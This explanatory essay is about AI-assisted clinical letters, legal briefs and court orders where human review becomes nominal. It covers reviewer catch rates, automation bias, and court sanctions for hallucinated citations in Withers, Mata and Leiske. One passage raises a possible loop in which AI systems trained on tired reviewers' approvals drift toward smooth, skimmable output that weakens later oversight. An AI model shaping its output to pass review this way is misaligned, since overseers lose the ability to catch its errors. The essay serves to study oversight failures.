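# What goes wrong when human review is treated as optional in AI-assisted clinical, legal and educational work

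## What human review does in AI-assisted work

Doctors, lawyers, judges and teachers increasingly use AI systems to draft consultation notes, briefs, court orders, marks and feedback. The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", which a July 2026 post on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, defines as any set-up where someone reviews or authorises the system's output before it takes effect. Regulators rely on the same idea. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that, under the Act, overseers should watch for anomalies, guard against their own over-reliance on the system and override it when necessary.

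Much of the trouble comes from the word "or" in the LexBlog definition, which treats reviewing a document and authorising it as alternatives, although they are different acts. Ten minutes is enough time to authorise a hundred letters, but not to review them.

After a hospital clinic appointment, software might transcribe the conversation, combine it with the patient's record and draft a letter to the family doctor. The specialist reads and signs the draft, the hospital sends it, and the family doctor changes a prescription because of it. If the draft contains a wrong dose, the specialist may notice because they had a different dose in mind before opening it. Otherwise, they may check the dose against the record, or withhold their signature because the number looks odd. Once the letter has gone, the family doctor, the pharmacist or the patient may still notice the error, but they have less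 to check it against, and the specialist's signature gives them a reason not to check.

Review, in the strict sense, means that a person compares the AI output with its source, or with an independent judgement, before the output takes effect. Reading the draft alone is a weaker check than it feels. It exposes contradictions and absurd numbers, but it does little to catch a hallucination, which is content that an AI system states as fact although no source supports it, because an invented sentence reads just like a true one. It cannot reveal an omission, which is something in the source that the draft should include but doesn't. If a clinical letter leaves out an allergy, for example, nothing on the page shows that it is missing, so the reviewer needs the record or a good memory of the patient.

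Human engagement is broader than review and covers everything a person's attention adds to the work, including forming a view of the case, correcting the text and deciding what to do. A specialist who writes a letter about a patient without AI has to decide what matters about that patient, and that thinking may change the treatment as well as the letter.

### Three ways engagement disappears

An organisation can skip human review, as when a hospital sends a letter drafted by software without anyone reading it. This is at least an open decision, because somebody chose it and anyone who asks will find that the letter was not checked.

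Staff can choose to check only a sample, such as one letter in five. Factories have controlled quality this way for a century, and it is reasonable where errors do little harm or are easy to reverse. A random sample also lets staff estimate how often the software makes mistakes.

Review can also become nominal, meaning that a person signs or approves AI output without checking it in a way that could reveal an error. Usually nobody decides to do this. The LexBlog post describes how reviewers under time pressure fall back on triage and "approve unless something obviously looks wrong". Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps). After enough requests for permission, users stop paying close attention to what they permit.

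Nominal review is the hardest of these to detect from outside, since it leaves the same signatures and timestamps as careful work. It can also be combined with sampling, as when a tired specialist reads one letter in five properly and signs the rest on trust. The hospital's files will still list every letter as reviewed by a specialist.

### How many errors get out

The number of errors that reach the world follows from four quantities. Let *n* be the number of documents, *e* the share of drafts that contain an error, *r* the share of drafts that someone reviews, and *c* the catch rate: the share of errors in the reviewed material that the reviewer notices and corrects. Then

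errors released = *n* × *e* × (1 − *r* × *c*)

The drafts contain *n* × *e* errors. A share *r* of these passes before a reviewer, who removes a share *c* of what passes. For 1,000 letters with errors in 4% of them and a catch rate of one half:

| What staff do | *r* | *c* | Errors released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | – | 40 |
| Check one letter in five | 0.2 | 0.5 | 36 |
| Check every letter | 1 | 0.5 | 20 |
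| Sign every letter, compare none | 1 | 0 | 40 |

Checking one letter in five removes four of the forty errors. People tend to expect more from a 20% sample, perhaps because they forget that reviewers also miss some of the errors in the letters they check. A hospital that reports a 100% review rate could be in either of the last two rows of the table.

A catch rate of one half may be optimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a planted-error study, in which researchers insert known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Physicians who checked AI-drafted patient messages caught only about a quarter to a third of errors and omissions. At that rate, reviewers who checked every letter would still miss 27 to 30 of the 40 errors.

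The simplified formula assumes that all errors are equally harmful, that each letter contains at most one, that corrections add no new mistakes and that staff choose the sample at random. If staff can pick out the risky letters instead, fewer errors are released. For example, if the fifth of letters they review contains half of the errors, the total released falls to 30.

Sampling also gives too low a figure when it is used to measure the error rate, because reviewers miss some errors. In the example, a sample of 200 letters will contain eight errors on average, and the reviewer will find four. The hospital then records an error rate of 2% when the true rate is 4%. If the reviewer tires and catches only a quarter of the errors, the recorded rate falls to 1%, and the software appears to have improved.

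### What a check costs

Software can draft a letter in seconds, but a reviewer must still check it against the source. This means finding the relevant passage in the record or recording and judging whether the letter represents it fairly. Someone who writes the letter without AI consults the source while writing. With an AI draft, consulting the source becomes a separate task and makes up most of the remaining work.

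*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of two analysts who use the same model to write a one-page brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The careless analyst saves 28 minutes more than the first, entirely by not checking the draft.

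The example is invented, but its proportions are plausible. When OpenAI announced GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks, it said that leading models could do such tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts. Lijo calculates that if an expert reviews every output, review time alone limits the speedup from GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, to 3.6 times, however good the drafts are. The GDPval paper's own estimate, which also counts the time spent redoing failed work, is 1.12 to 1.39 times. Some work takes longer with AI than without it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which cumbersome explanations led people either to check less or to spend longer checking than the task itself would have taken.

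So the catch rate depends partly on how long the reviewer spends checking. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an existing error within *t* minutes is 1 − exp(−*t*/*k*), where *k* is the average time it takes to find one. With *k* at five minutes, as in Lijo's main example, catching half of the errors takes about three and a half minutes a letter, or 58 hours for the thousand letters. Catching 90% takes eleven and a half minutes a letter, or 192 hours, because each additional minute catches fewer errors than the one before.

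Sensible reviewers spend less time checking when they expect fewer errors, so better software may not reduce the number of errors that escape review. Suppose an error takes ten minutes to fix before a letter is sent and ten hours afterwards. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows that 4% of drafts contain errors should spend nearly eight minutes on each letter and will catch 79% of the errors. If the software improves until only 1% of drafts contain errors, the reviewer should spend about fifty seconds on each letter and will catch 15%. The work is faster, but between eight and nine errors per thousand letters escape in both cases. In this example, fewer errors escape only when the error rate falls below about 0.85%, the point at which checking stops being worthwhile.

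That reviewer knows the true error rate. A reviewer who believes that software with a 4% error rate fails only 0.4% of the time will not check at all, and all forty errors will get through. Lijo calls the result of over-trust "faster and worse". The number of missed errors stays constant only under the exponential search curve, but the result about over-trust holds under any of the curves. Lijo also tested over-trust, on AI reviewers rather than people. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

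Measuring the true error rate is slow. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%, an auditor has to check 352 drafts and find no errors. This assumes the auditor misses none. If the auditor catches only half of the errors, the number of drafts required roughly doubles.

### Attention is not constant either

Review time matters, but people can spend it without paying attention. Much of the thinking on this problem goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about chemical plants and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave the same operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. The remaining job is harder than the one the machine took over, because an operator who no longer runs the plant loses a sense of what it is doing, yet has to step in when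 something unusual happens.

Her remarks on monitoring are the most relevant to review. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, she wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Managers who wanted to force attention made operators keep a written log, but she noted that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". She was describing nominal review forty years ago. She also wrote that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". If the computer is there because human judgement is not good enough, the human has no good basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept.

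Bainbridge's operator could log numbers without noticing what they were, and a specialist can approve a clinic letter in the same way, without taking in what it says. Other parts of the comparison don't apply. Reading is more active than watching a dial, and the specialist can read the letter at any pace, whereas the operator had to keep up with a computer in real time. The specialist can also know things about the patient that were never entered into the software.

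In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on two related lapses, complacency and automation bias. Complacency is a failure to monitor the machine, and it appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available information contradicts it. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to fail to act on problems the machine doesn't flag. They found both lapses in novices and experts. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and they concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

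*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports 2026 experiments in which a warning reduced how much people adopted an AI system's bias, so any claim that warnings do nothing now looks too strong. The participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task, so it is unclear how much a warning would help a specialist who has already checked dozens of letters that day. There is also a risk that people will trust language models more than they trusted alarm lights or risk scores, because the models write fluently and confidently. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

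### Rare errors are easier to miss

Good software makes few errors, so its reviewers are looking for something rare, and people often miss rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this in 2005 with volunteers who searched images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Radiologists and US airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that most attempts to reduce this effect have had little success.

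How often reviewers miss an error may depend on how rare that kind of error is, not on how rare errors are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If 4% of letters contain some error, each particular kind, such as a wrong dose, a missing allergy, or the left knee in place of the right, may appear in far fewer than 1%.

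Adding reviewers can increase the number of missed cases. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, even though they knew the proportion. Majority votes among seven judgements missed even more. This is because, if each voter independently finds the target with probability *p*, a majority of three finds it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is smaller than *p* whenever *p* is below one half.

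Requiring a majority of readers to stop a letter can let through errors that one reader caught. If either of two readers can stop a letter alone, and each independently catches 48.9% of errors, together they catch 74%. But that independence is hard to achieve. Epping and colleagues stress that people who see the same stream of mostly normal cases acquire the same bias, so they miss the same errors.

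Researchers have not settled why rarity has this effect. The older explanation is that searchers shift their threshold and become readier to answer "nothing here". Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose that searchers' minds wander. Sixty people looked for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the trials the researchers asked whether their minds had been on the task. Accuracy was lower when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the rarity effect. The researchers do not claim that it explains the whole effect, since the statistical margin between the competing models was often small. Breaks and shorter sessions help if the cause is mind wandering, but they would do less for someone who is alert and has learned to expect nothing.

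All of these experiments used pictures. Comparing a letter with a medical record is a different activity, so applying the results to it is an inference, though a natural one. If the inference holds, studies that plant errors probably overestimate how well reviewers catch errors in real work, because researchers tend to plant errors at a higher rate than good software produces them.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

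Bainbridge's operators lost their skills through disuse. Mitchell and colleagues, two of them at the AI company Hugging Face and one at the research institute Data & Society, argue in their 2026 position paper that the same happens to people who supervise AI: "oversight degrades the overseer". Part of their claim is that overseers lose skill over time, which needs evidence of its own. Another part is that an AI agent produces plans, intermediate steps and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so the overseer falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming the agent followed its plan.

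Their most original point is that weak review can make later review weaker through training. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signals from users, including approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training can push the system towards smooth summaries that are easy to skim, which weaken the next review further. In the formula, past approvals would lower *c*. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential loop and don't claim that anyone has measured it.

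Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people may adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. A clinic letter falls somewhere between the two, and the objection is stronger there than for agents because the reviewer has one output to check against one record. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools help but doubt that they are enough, and a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gives some support to that doubt. They built an interface that set out the requirements of a task and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Their twelve participants found errors faster with it but were hardly more accurate overall, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study is small, but a tool that makes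 reviewers more confident without helping them catch more errors is a poor safeguard, and its users are unlikely to notice the problem.

Two of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues list directly affect how many errors reviewers catch. Reviewers can record their own view before they see the machine's, which gives them something independent to compare it with. Managers can also plant known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, and count how many the reviewers find. Bainbridge had earlier advised against a version of this, because she thought operators would stop trusting a system if its failure rate was artificially raised. But a little distrust may help reviewers whose job is to doubt the drafts. In a field experiment on a medical image-labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells in the real work at 20% but raised it to 50% in the practice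 items on which labellers received feedback. The labellers then missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work but raised more false alarms.

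## Court filings with invented citations

Failed review is unusually easy to see in legal briefs. A lawyer who cites an earlier decision says exactly where to find it, so anyone with a legal database can check whether it exists. When it doesn't, the judge can make the lawyers explain themselves at a hearing, and often publishes what they said.

*Withers v. City of Aberdeen* was a dispute over legal fees between Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, and a city in Mississippi. In late 2025, both sides filed briefs citing decisions that no court had issued. Judge Sharion Aycock of the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi explained how this happened in the *Sanctions Order* of 8 June 2026.

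### Six invented cases, four signatures

Each side had two lawyers. An out-of-state lawyer wrote the briefs, and a Mississippi lawyer served as local counsel. Local counsel sponsors the out-of-state lawyer and, under the court's rules, remains responsible for the conduct of the case.

Kathleen Wilson, who wrote for Withers, used an AI drafting program called First Drafts and cited two cases that don't exist. Kathryn Williams, who wrote for the city, used her firm's AI research software and cited four nonexistent cases across two briefs. Neither looked up the cases. Local counsel on both sides didn't know that their colleagues were using AI. Shauncey Hunter Ridgeway, local counsel for Withers, had received drafts and discussed their substance with Wilson, but she didn't check the citations. Mark McClinton, local counsel for the city, hadn't seen the briefs. He had allowed Williams to put his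 signature on earlier filings that he hadn't read, and he accepted that she could reasonably take this as permission to continue.

The court discovered the problem when it tried to find the cases. In the earlier *Order to Show Cause* (2025), Aycock told the lawyers to bring two copies of each case to a hearing. They admitted that the citations came from unverified AI output. All four said they first learned from the judge that their own briefs cited invented cases. The sanctions order mentions no complaint from either side about the other's citations, so apparently neither side checked them, despite having the strongest motive to do so.

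| Lawyer | Part in the briefs | Firm's AI policy | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, for Withers | Drafted with AI and signed | None | $2,500 fine, removal from the case, two-year ban from the district, course on AI ethics |
| Ridgeway, local counsel for Withers | Discussed drafts and signed | Yes | $1,000 fine, removal from the case |
| Williams, for the city | Researched with AI, drafted and signed | Yes, with a duty to verify | $3,500 fine, removal from the case, two-year ban from the district |
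| McClinton, local counsel for the city | Let Williams sign for him | None | $1,000 fine, removal from the case |

Aycock also referred all four to disciplinary bodies. She found that Wilson and Williams had acted in bad faith and that the local lawyers had been careless.

The clients suffered too. Aycock cancelled a trial set for March 2026 and could not rule on the city's request to decide the case without one, because the briefs on that request were unreliable. Both sides then had 60 days to find new lawyers.

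After the judge's first order, Ridgeway checked every citation in Withers's filings, a step she had previously skipped. Her chart of the results included a fake quotation and other misstatements of law that the court had not listed, so she was evidently able to catch the errors once she looked for them.

### The precedent from 2023

Lawyers had already had a public warning in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research in that case because their legal research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that their brief cited at least six nonexistent decisions, with quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

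Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because of what they did after others had raised the problem.

The lawyers in *Withers* owned up much sooner, but ignorance was no longer a plausible excuse. When Wilson told Aycock she hadn't known what a hallucinated case was, Aycock didn't believe her.

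### How an invented case gets through

One of the city's invented citations was *Miller v. City of Greenville*, 243 So. 2d 81, 83 (Miss. 1971). The numbers refer to volume 243 of the Southern Reporter's second series, the page where the decision starts (81), and the page cited (83). The brackets give the court and the year. A language model trained on many thousands of citations can produce a new one with every part a lawyer expects to see, without looking anything up.

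The content was also plausible. Four of the six invented names include Greenville, Tupelo or Grenada, which are Mississippi cities and the sort of parties one would expect in a dispute with another city in the state. The docket number of a fifth case, *Buckner v. Walker*, contains the letters SA, as does the docket number of *Withers*. Those are the initials of Sharion Aycock, the judge who was going to read the brief, so the software had apparently attributed an invented decision to her.

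When AI drafts a brief, as when it drafts a clinic letter, consulting the sources is a separate task. Lawyers have presumably always copied some citations unread from other people's briefs, but somebody had opened those cases. If a brief cites 30 cases and looking each one up takes a minute, confirming that they exist takes half an hour. If reading enough of each case to confirm what the court decided takes ten minutes, confirming that they support the argument takes another five hours.

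Lawyers who are already sure of the law have little reason to spend time checking citations. Williams stressed at the hearing that the legal propositions in her briefs were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for this and quoted an Alabama court that had called the same defence a "stroke of pure luck". The Alabama court reasoned that leniency would make unverified AI more tempting to lawyers already confident of their conclusions.

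A lawyer who doesn't read the cases an AI cites may also miss an exception that applies to the client, or a passage that the other side will use. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) includes among AI's mistakes in legal work arguments that subtly hurt the client, which a lawyer can miss even when every cited case is real.

### What the signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or files a brief, including a person without a lawyer, certifies that its legal arguments are based on existing law or make a serious case for changing it. They certify this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Courts judge the inquiry by an objective standard as of the moment of signing, so an honest belief that the cases were real is no defence. Castel wrote that "a fake opinion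 is not 'existing law'" when he applied the rule to AI in *Mata*.

Judges now treat checking citations as part of any reasonable inquiry, although the text of the rule doesn't tell lawyers to open every case. Aycock, quoting an Oklahoma decision, wrote that lawyers cannot outsource this duty to technology or delegate it to co-counsel.

The American Bar Association's 2024 ethics guidance, Formal Opinion 512, leaves more room for judgement. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the opinion makes the necessary level of verification depend on the tool and the task, and gives no figure. It also tells lawyers who manage firms to set clear policies on AI. A lawyer might read the verification standard as permission to check less when the tool is good. That may be sensible for an internal summary, but it is risky for citations in a brief, because judges have shown no sign of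 accepting the use of a good tool as a substitute for checking them.

In *Withers*, Wilson relied on the software, Ridgeway relied on Wilson, and the court should have been able to rely on both. Adding signatures adds no review if each signer assumes that somebody else has done the reading. The US District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers on one side of a patent case had all violated Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authority. It imposed no further sanctions on one of them and punished the others according to their roles.

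### Drafts that arrive at the last minute

Local counsel who want to check a filing may not have time. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a 2026 order by a federal magistrate judge in Delaware, who found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. Local counsel was not fined after explaining that he had received the filing at the last minute, though he took responsibility for its errors.

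If a brief with 30 citations arrives an hour before the deadline, local counsel has two minutes for each, which is enough to confirm that the cases exist but far too little to read them. With ten minutes left, counsel can't even look up every case and must either sign on trust or let the client miss the deadline. Missing the deadline is certain to do immediate harm, while signing on trust will probably do none because most briefs are fine, and the lawyer may have done it many times without trouble.

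Sparing the local lawyer was lenient compared with *Withers*, where both local lawyers paid fines and lost the case. It was fair, because he had no real chance to check the draft. But a lawyer who expects leniency over late drafts has less reason to insist on early ones, and only insisting would have given him time to check. Local counsel could refuse to sign anything that arrives on the day of the deadline, which would cause few problems outside real emergencies.

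In *Withers*, McClinton had given up the chance to read any filing before it was submitted, under an arrangement that had nothing to do with time pressure. He received an automatic notice after each filing but did not change the arrangement.

### Real cases, invented law

Looking up a citation exposes an invented case, but it is much less useful for catching a brief that misquotes or misdescribes a real one. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* distinguishes four kinds of legal hallucination and rates the wholly invented case as the easiest to catch with verification tools. Even for *Mata*, Charlotin's entry lists seven misrepresentations of case law alongside the fabrications. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, thought the problem now often took the form of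 false quotations or false statements of law.

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over the advance payment of legal fees, shows how such an error can survive a correction. Richard Rollo, a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger, signed a brief for the plaintiffs, filed on 22 January 2026. Five days later the defendants' lawyers pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day Rollo's side admitted using generative AI to revise the text without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks around the false statements of law but kept the statements.

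In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will describes a corrected brief that still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that fiduciaries (people who must act in another's interest, such as company directors) almost always have a financial stake aligned with the entity they serve. *Perconti* is a real Delaware decision from 2002, but it concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and does not contain that idea.

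Removing the quotation marks made the brief harder to check. A reader can search a decision for quoted words and see within seconds that they are missing. A paraphrase has no exact words to search for, so somebody has to read the decision to establish that the point isn't there. This is similar to finding an omission in a clinical letter, and it takes ten minutes rather than one.

Rollo's side then complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with them before going to the court, and insisted that the authorities were real and supported their arguments. Will replied that lawyers have nothing to negotiate when one of them has submitted false citations. On 1 July she ordered Rollo to explain why the flawed propositions had stayed in and to say whether he had personally read the decisions when he made the correction. She also ordered his firm to describe its AI policies and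 training.

Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), whose sources include the court's sanctions opinion of 13 November. He was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, and used it to help draft and condense arguments. He handed the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In July, Will had already written that counsel cannot fulfil the duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

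The false law may not have changed the result, since Will already knew about the errors when she ruled for Rollo's clients on the underlying question in February. But the defendants' lawyers had to find the errors, write to the court about them, and write again when the correction failed. They would not have had to do any of this if the person who cited *Perconti* had read it.

Lawyers in an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, similarly deleted fake cases but left in the statements of law that those cases were cited to support. According to Vaquill, the court called this a coverup. The $110,204.38 listed for the case is the largest amount for US lawyers in Charlotin's database, although such amounts can include the other side's legal fees as well as penalties.

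### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting court decisions on filings with invented citations in April 2025 because he could find little data on how common they were. His page listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. The total had reached 2,184 by 10 October, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives 2,334 on 23 November. The United States has the most cases, partly because its court records are easier to search. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a separate British tracker that reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

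An entry in Charlotin's database is a decision in which a court or tribunal discusses AI use in more than passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated content. Charlotin leaves out bare allegations, with some exceptions that he describes as a judgement call. Each decision counts once, however many fake citations it deals with. Some entries record only a warning or an order to explain, not a punishment.

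Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October and counted 1,492 US entries. Of these, 885 (about 59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. One involved both, and about 20 involved others, such as experts and judges. People representing themselves have the same Rule 11 duty as lawyers, but no legal training and often no paid database. The coding has occasional mistakes. A researcher at Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, examined 117 early entries for US lawyers and other legal staff and found that two concerned self-represented people and one was a duplicate.

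None of this gives an error rate, because the database covers only bad citations that the filer missed, a court learned about, and a judge chose to discuss. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI or how many invented cases go unnoticed, including some that judges repeat in their own writing. The count could rise because AI use has grown, because judges have become more suspicious, or because lawyers have become more careless.

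*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, estimates a rate of one documented hallucination per 41,000 US cases. It divides the about 40 million cases filed since January 2023 by the 955 or so hallucinations documented at the time. Clio concedes that the figure leaves out errors nobody caught. The 40 million also include every case in which nobody used AI, and probably many in which nobody filed a brief with citations. The rate for AI-assisted briefs must be higher, but the database doesn't show whether it is ten or a thousand times higher.

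Charlotin himself thinks there are relatively few cases and that hallucinations are not a major problem. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) cites the Fifth Circuit's count of only 239 US lawyer cases in February to support a similar view. This is a fair point about documented cases, since a profession that files millions of documents will always produce a few hundred bad ones.

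### Have sanctions, policies and training helped?

US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by 12 October. The *Mata* fine and its publicity didn't stop the increase, but AI use was growing quickly over the same period, so they may have slowed it. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

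The number of cases per quarter now seems to be falling, though by less than the current figures suggest. Robert reports 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. The latest figures will grow as Charlotin finds more decisions. His database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 then recorded for the fourth quarter, so some of the additions were probably older decisions. But the database is also growing more slowly, by about three and a half cases a day since October, compared with about five a day between May and October.

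Charlotin attributes it largely to better models and tools. If he is right, the drafts contain fewer invented cases, and lawyers may be checking no more than before, or even less, as Lijo's model predicts for reviewers who see fewer errors. The subtler mistakes are also less likely to reach the database, because a judge has to read the cited decision to notice them.

Sanctions have become harsher since *Mata*. The law firm Steptoe pairs *Withers* with *Lnu v. Blanche*, in which the Ninth Circuit appeals court had suspended two immigration lawyers five days earlier. Vaquill reports that each lawyer received a six-month suspension from practice before that court and a $2,500 fine. Most cases end more mildly. Only 116 of the 587 US lawyer entries record a professional sanction, and 158 record a dollar figure, with a median of $3,000. A lawyer who skips five hours of reading per brief and bills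 that time elsewhere at $300 an hour gains $1,500 a brief. The median fine would cancel that gain only if it followed every second brief. Suspension and public embarrassment harm a lawyer far more, so the fine is probably the least important part of the deterrent.

Wilson filed invented citations again even after a hearing. On 16 and 18 March 2026, two months after she apologised to Aycock in person, she filed two documents containing nonexistent cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court, which sanctioned her in April. Aycock concluded that the apology had not been sincere. The example is discouraging, though it involves only one lawyer, and lawyers who learned their lesson would not appear in a second order.

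Judges also reduce penalties when lawyers are candid about their errors. The US District Court for the District of Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer who disclosed his AI errors quickly and took full responsibility. This leniency gives lawyers a good reason to admit an error once they find it, and might have prevented the second round of letters in *Leiske*, but it gives them much less reason to look for errors before filing.

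Firm policies have a poor record in these cases. Williams was a partner at a firm that required lawyers to verify the software's output. Ridgeway's firm also had an AI policy, though she didn't use AI herself and instead failed to check a colleague's citations. Training did no better. Williams had attended professional courses in 2025, most of which covered AI. Of the two drafters in Wilson's case, only Wilson hadn't taken a course, so Aycock ordered her to take one. Still, court orders describe only the policies and courses that failed. When a firm's rule leads a lawyer to catch a fake case before filing, there is no order, so nobody can tell from this evidence how often such rules work.

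The Fifth Circuit considered but rejected a rule requiring filers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy. The rule would probably have added little, since Rule 11 already makes a signature a certification, and all four lawyers in *Withers* had signed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a newer rule change that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and are accurately cited. The accuracy requirement would cover *Perconti*, provided that someone reads the cited authorities.

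### Better tools and automatic checks

Software built for lawyers usually searches a collection of real documents before it writes, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. This should make wholly invented cases rarer, but the model can still misread what it retrieves. *Hallucination Free?*, a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues cited by UNC Law Library, found that leading legal research tools of this kind hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those figures come from an earlier generation of models and are not a reliable estimate for tools on sale at the end of 2026.

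More recent evidence consists mostly of individual failures. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI assistant from Thomson Reuters, which also runs the legal research service Westlaw. The Sixth Circuit appeals court warned that tools from reputable suppliers can still make errors. In Vaquill's count, 117 of the US lawyer entries name a tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. Ranking the products by safety would require knowing how many lawyers use each one.

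Software can also do part of the checking. Hicks works for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that offers free tools for comparing AI output with real court records. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, consider the same approach for courts, after helping to identify over 1,000 filings with hallucinated citations. Confirming that a citation leads to a real decision is a lookup, which a computer can repeat thirty times without a lapse in attention. Having a lawyer do it by hand would add cost and probably catch fewer invented citations.

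A reliable citation lookup would have flagged all six cases in *Withers* before anyone signed the filing. It would have passed *Perconti*, because that case exists at the citation the brief gave. A lawyer whose 30 citations are all genuine still has five hours of reading to do, and the clean lookup report gives them a reason to skip it.

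## Court orders that rest on unchecked AI text

A judge who finds an invented case in a brief can ignore it, but an order that contains an invention already has legal force, and the people bound by it have to get it changed. On 23 July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, each removed an order from the public record after lawyers reported errors in it.

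Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges what had happened. They replied in October through the Administrative Office of the US Courts, and their letters are the main evidence of how the errors got through.

| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | Law school intern | Law clerk |
| Tool and purpose | ChatGPT, for legal research | Perplexity, for drafting from the public case file |
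| Step that chambers missed | Several levels of review, including citation checks | The same |
| Who reported the errors | Defence lawyers, after 22 days | The state's lawyers, after two days |
| Changes afterwards | Written ban on AI for research and drafting, stronger review | Second clerk reviews every draft, staff print every cited case |

### The two withdrawn orders

Neals's opinion concerned a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. Grassley (2025) listed the errors that the defence lawyers had reported. The opinion attributed to the defendants two statements that did not appear in the cited sources. It also misquoted earlier decisions and said that judges had refused to dismiss lawsuits that they had dismissed. Those decisions were real, so checking that they existed would not have revealed the misquotations or the wrong outcomes. Neals (2025) wrote that the intern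 had used ChatGPT without permission and without telling anyone.

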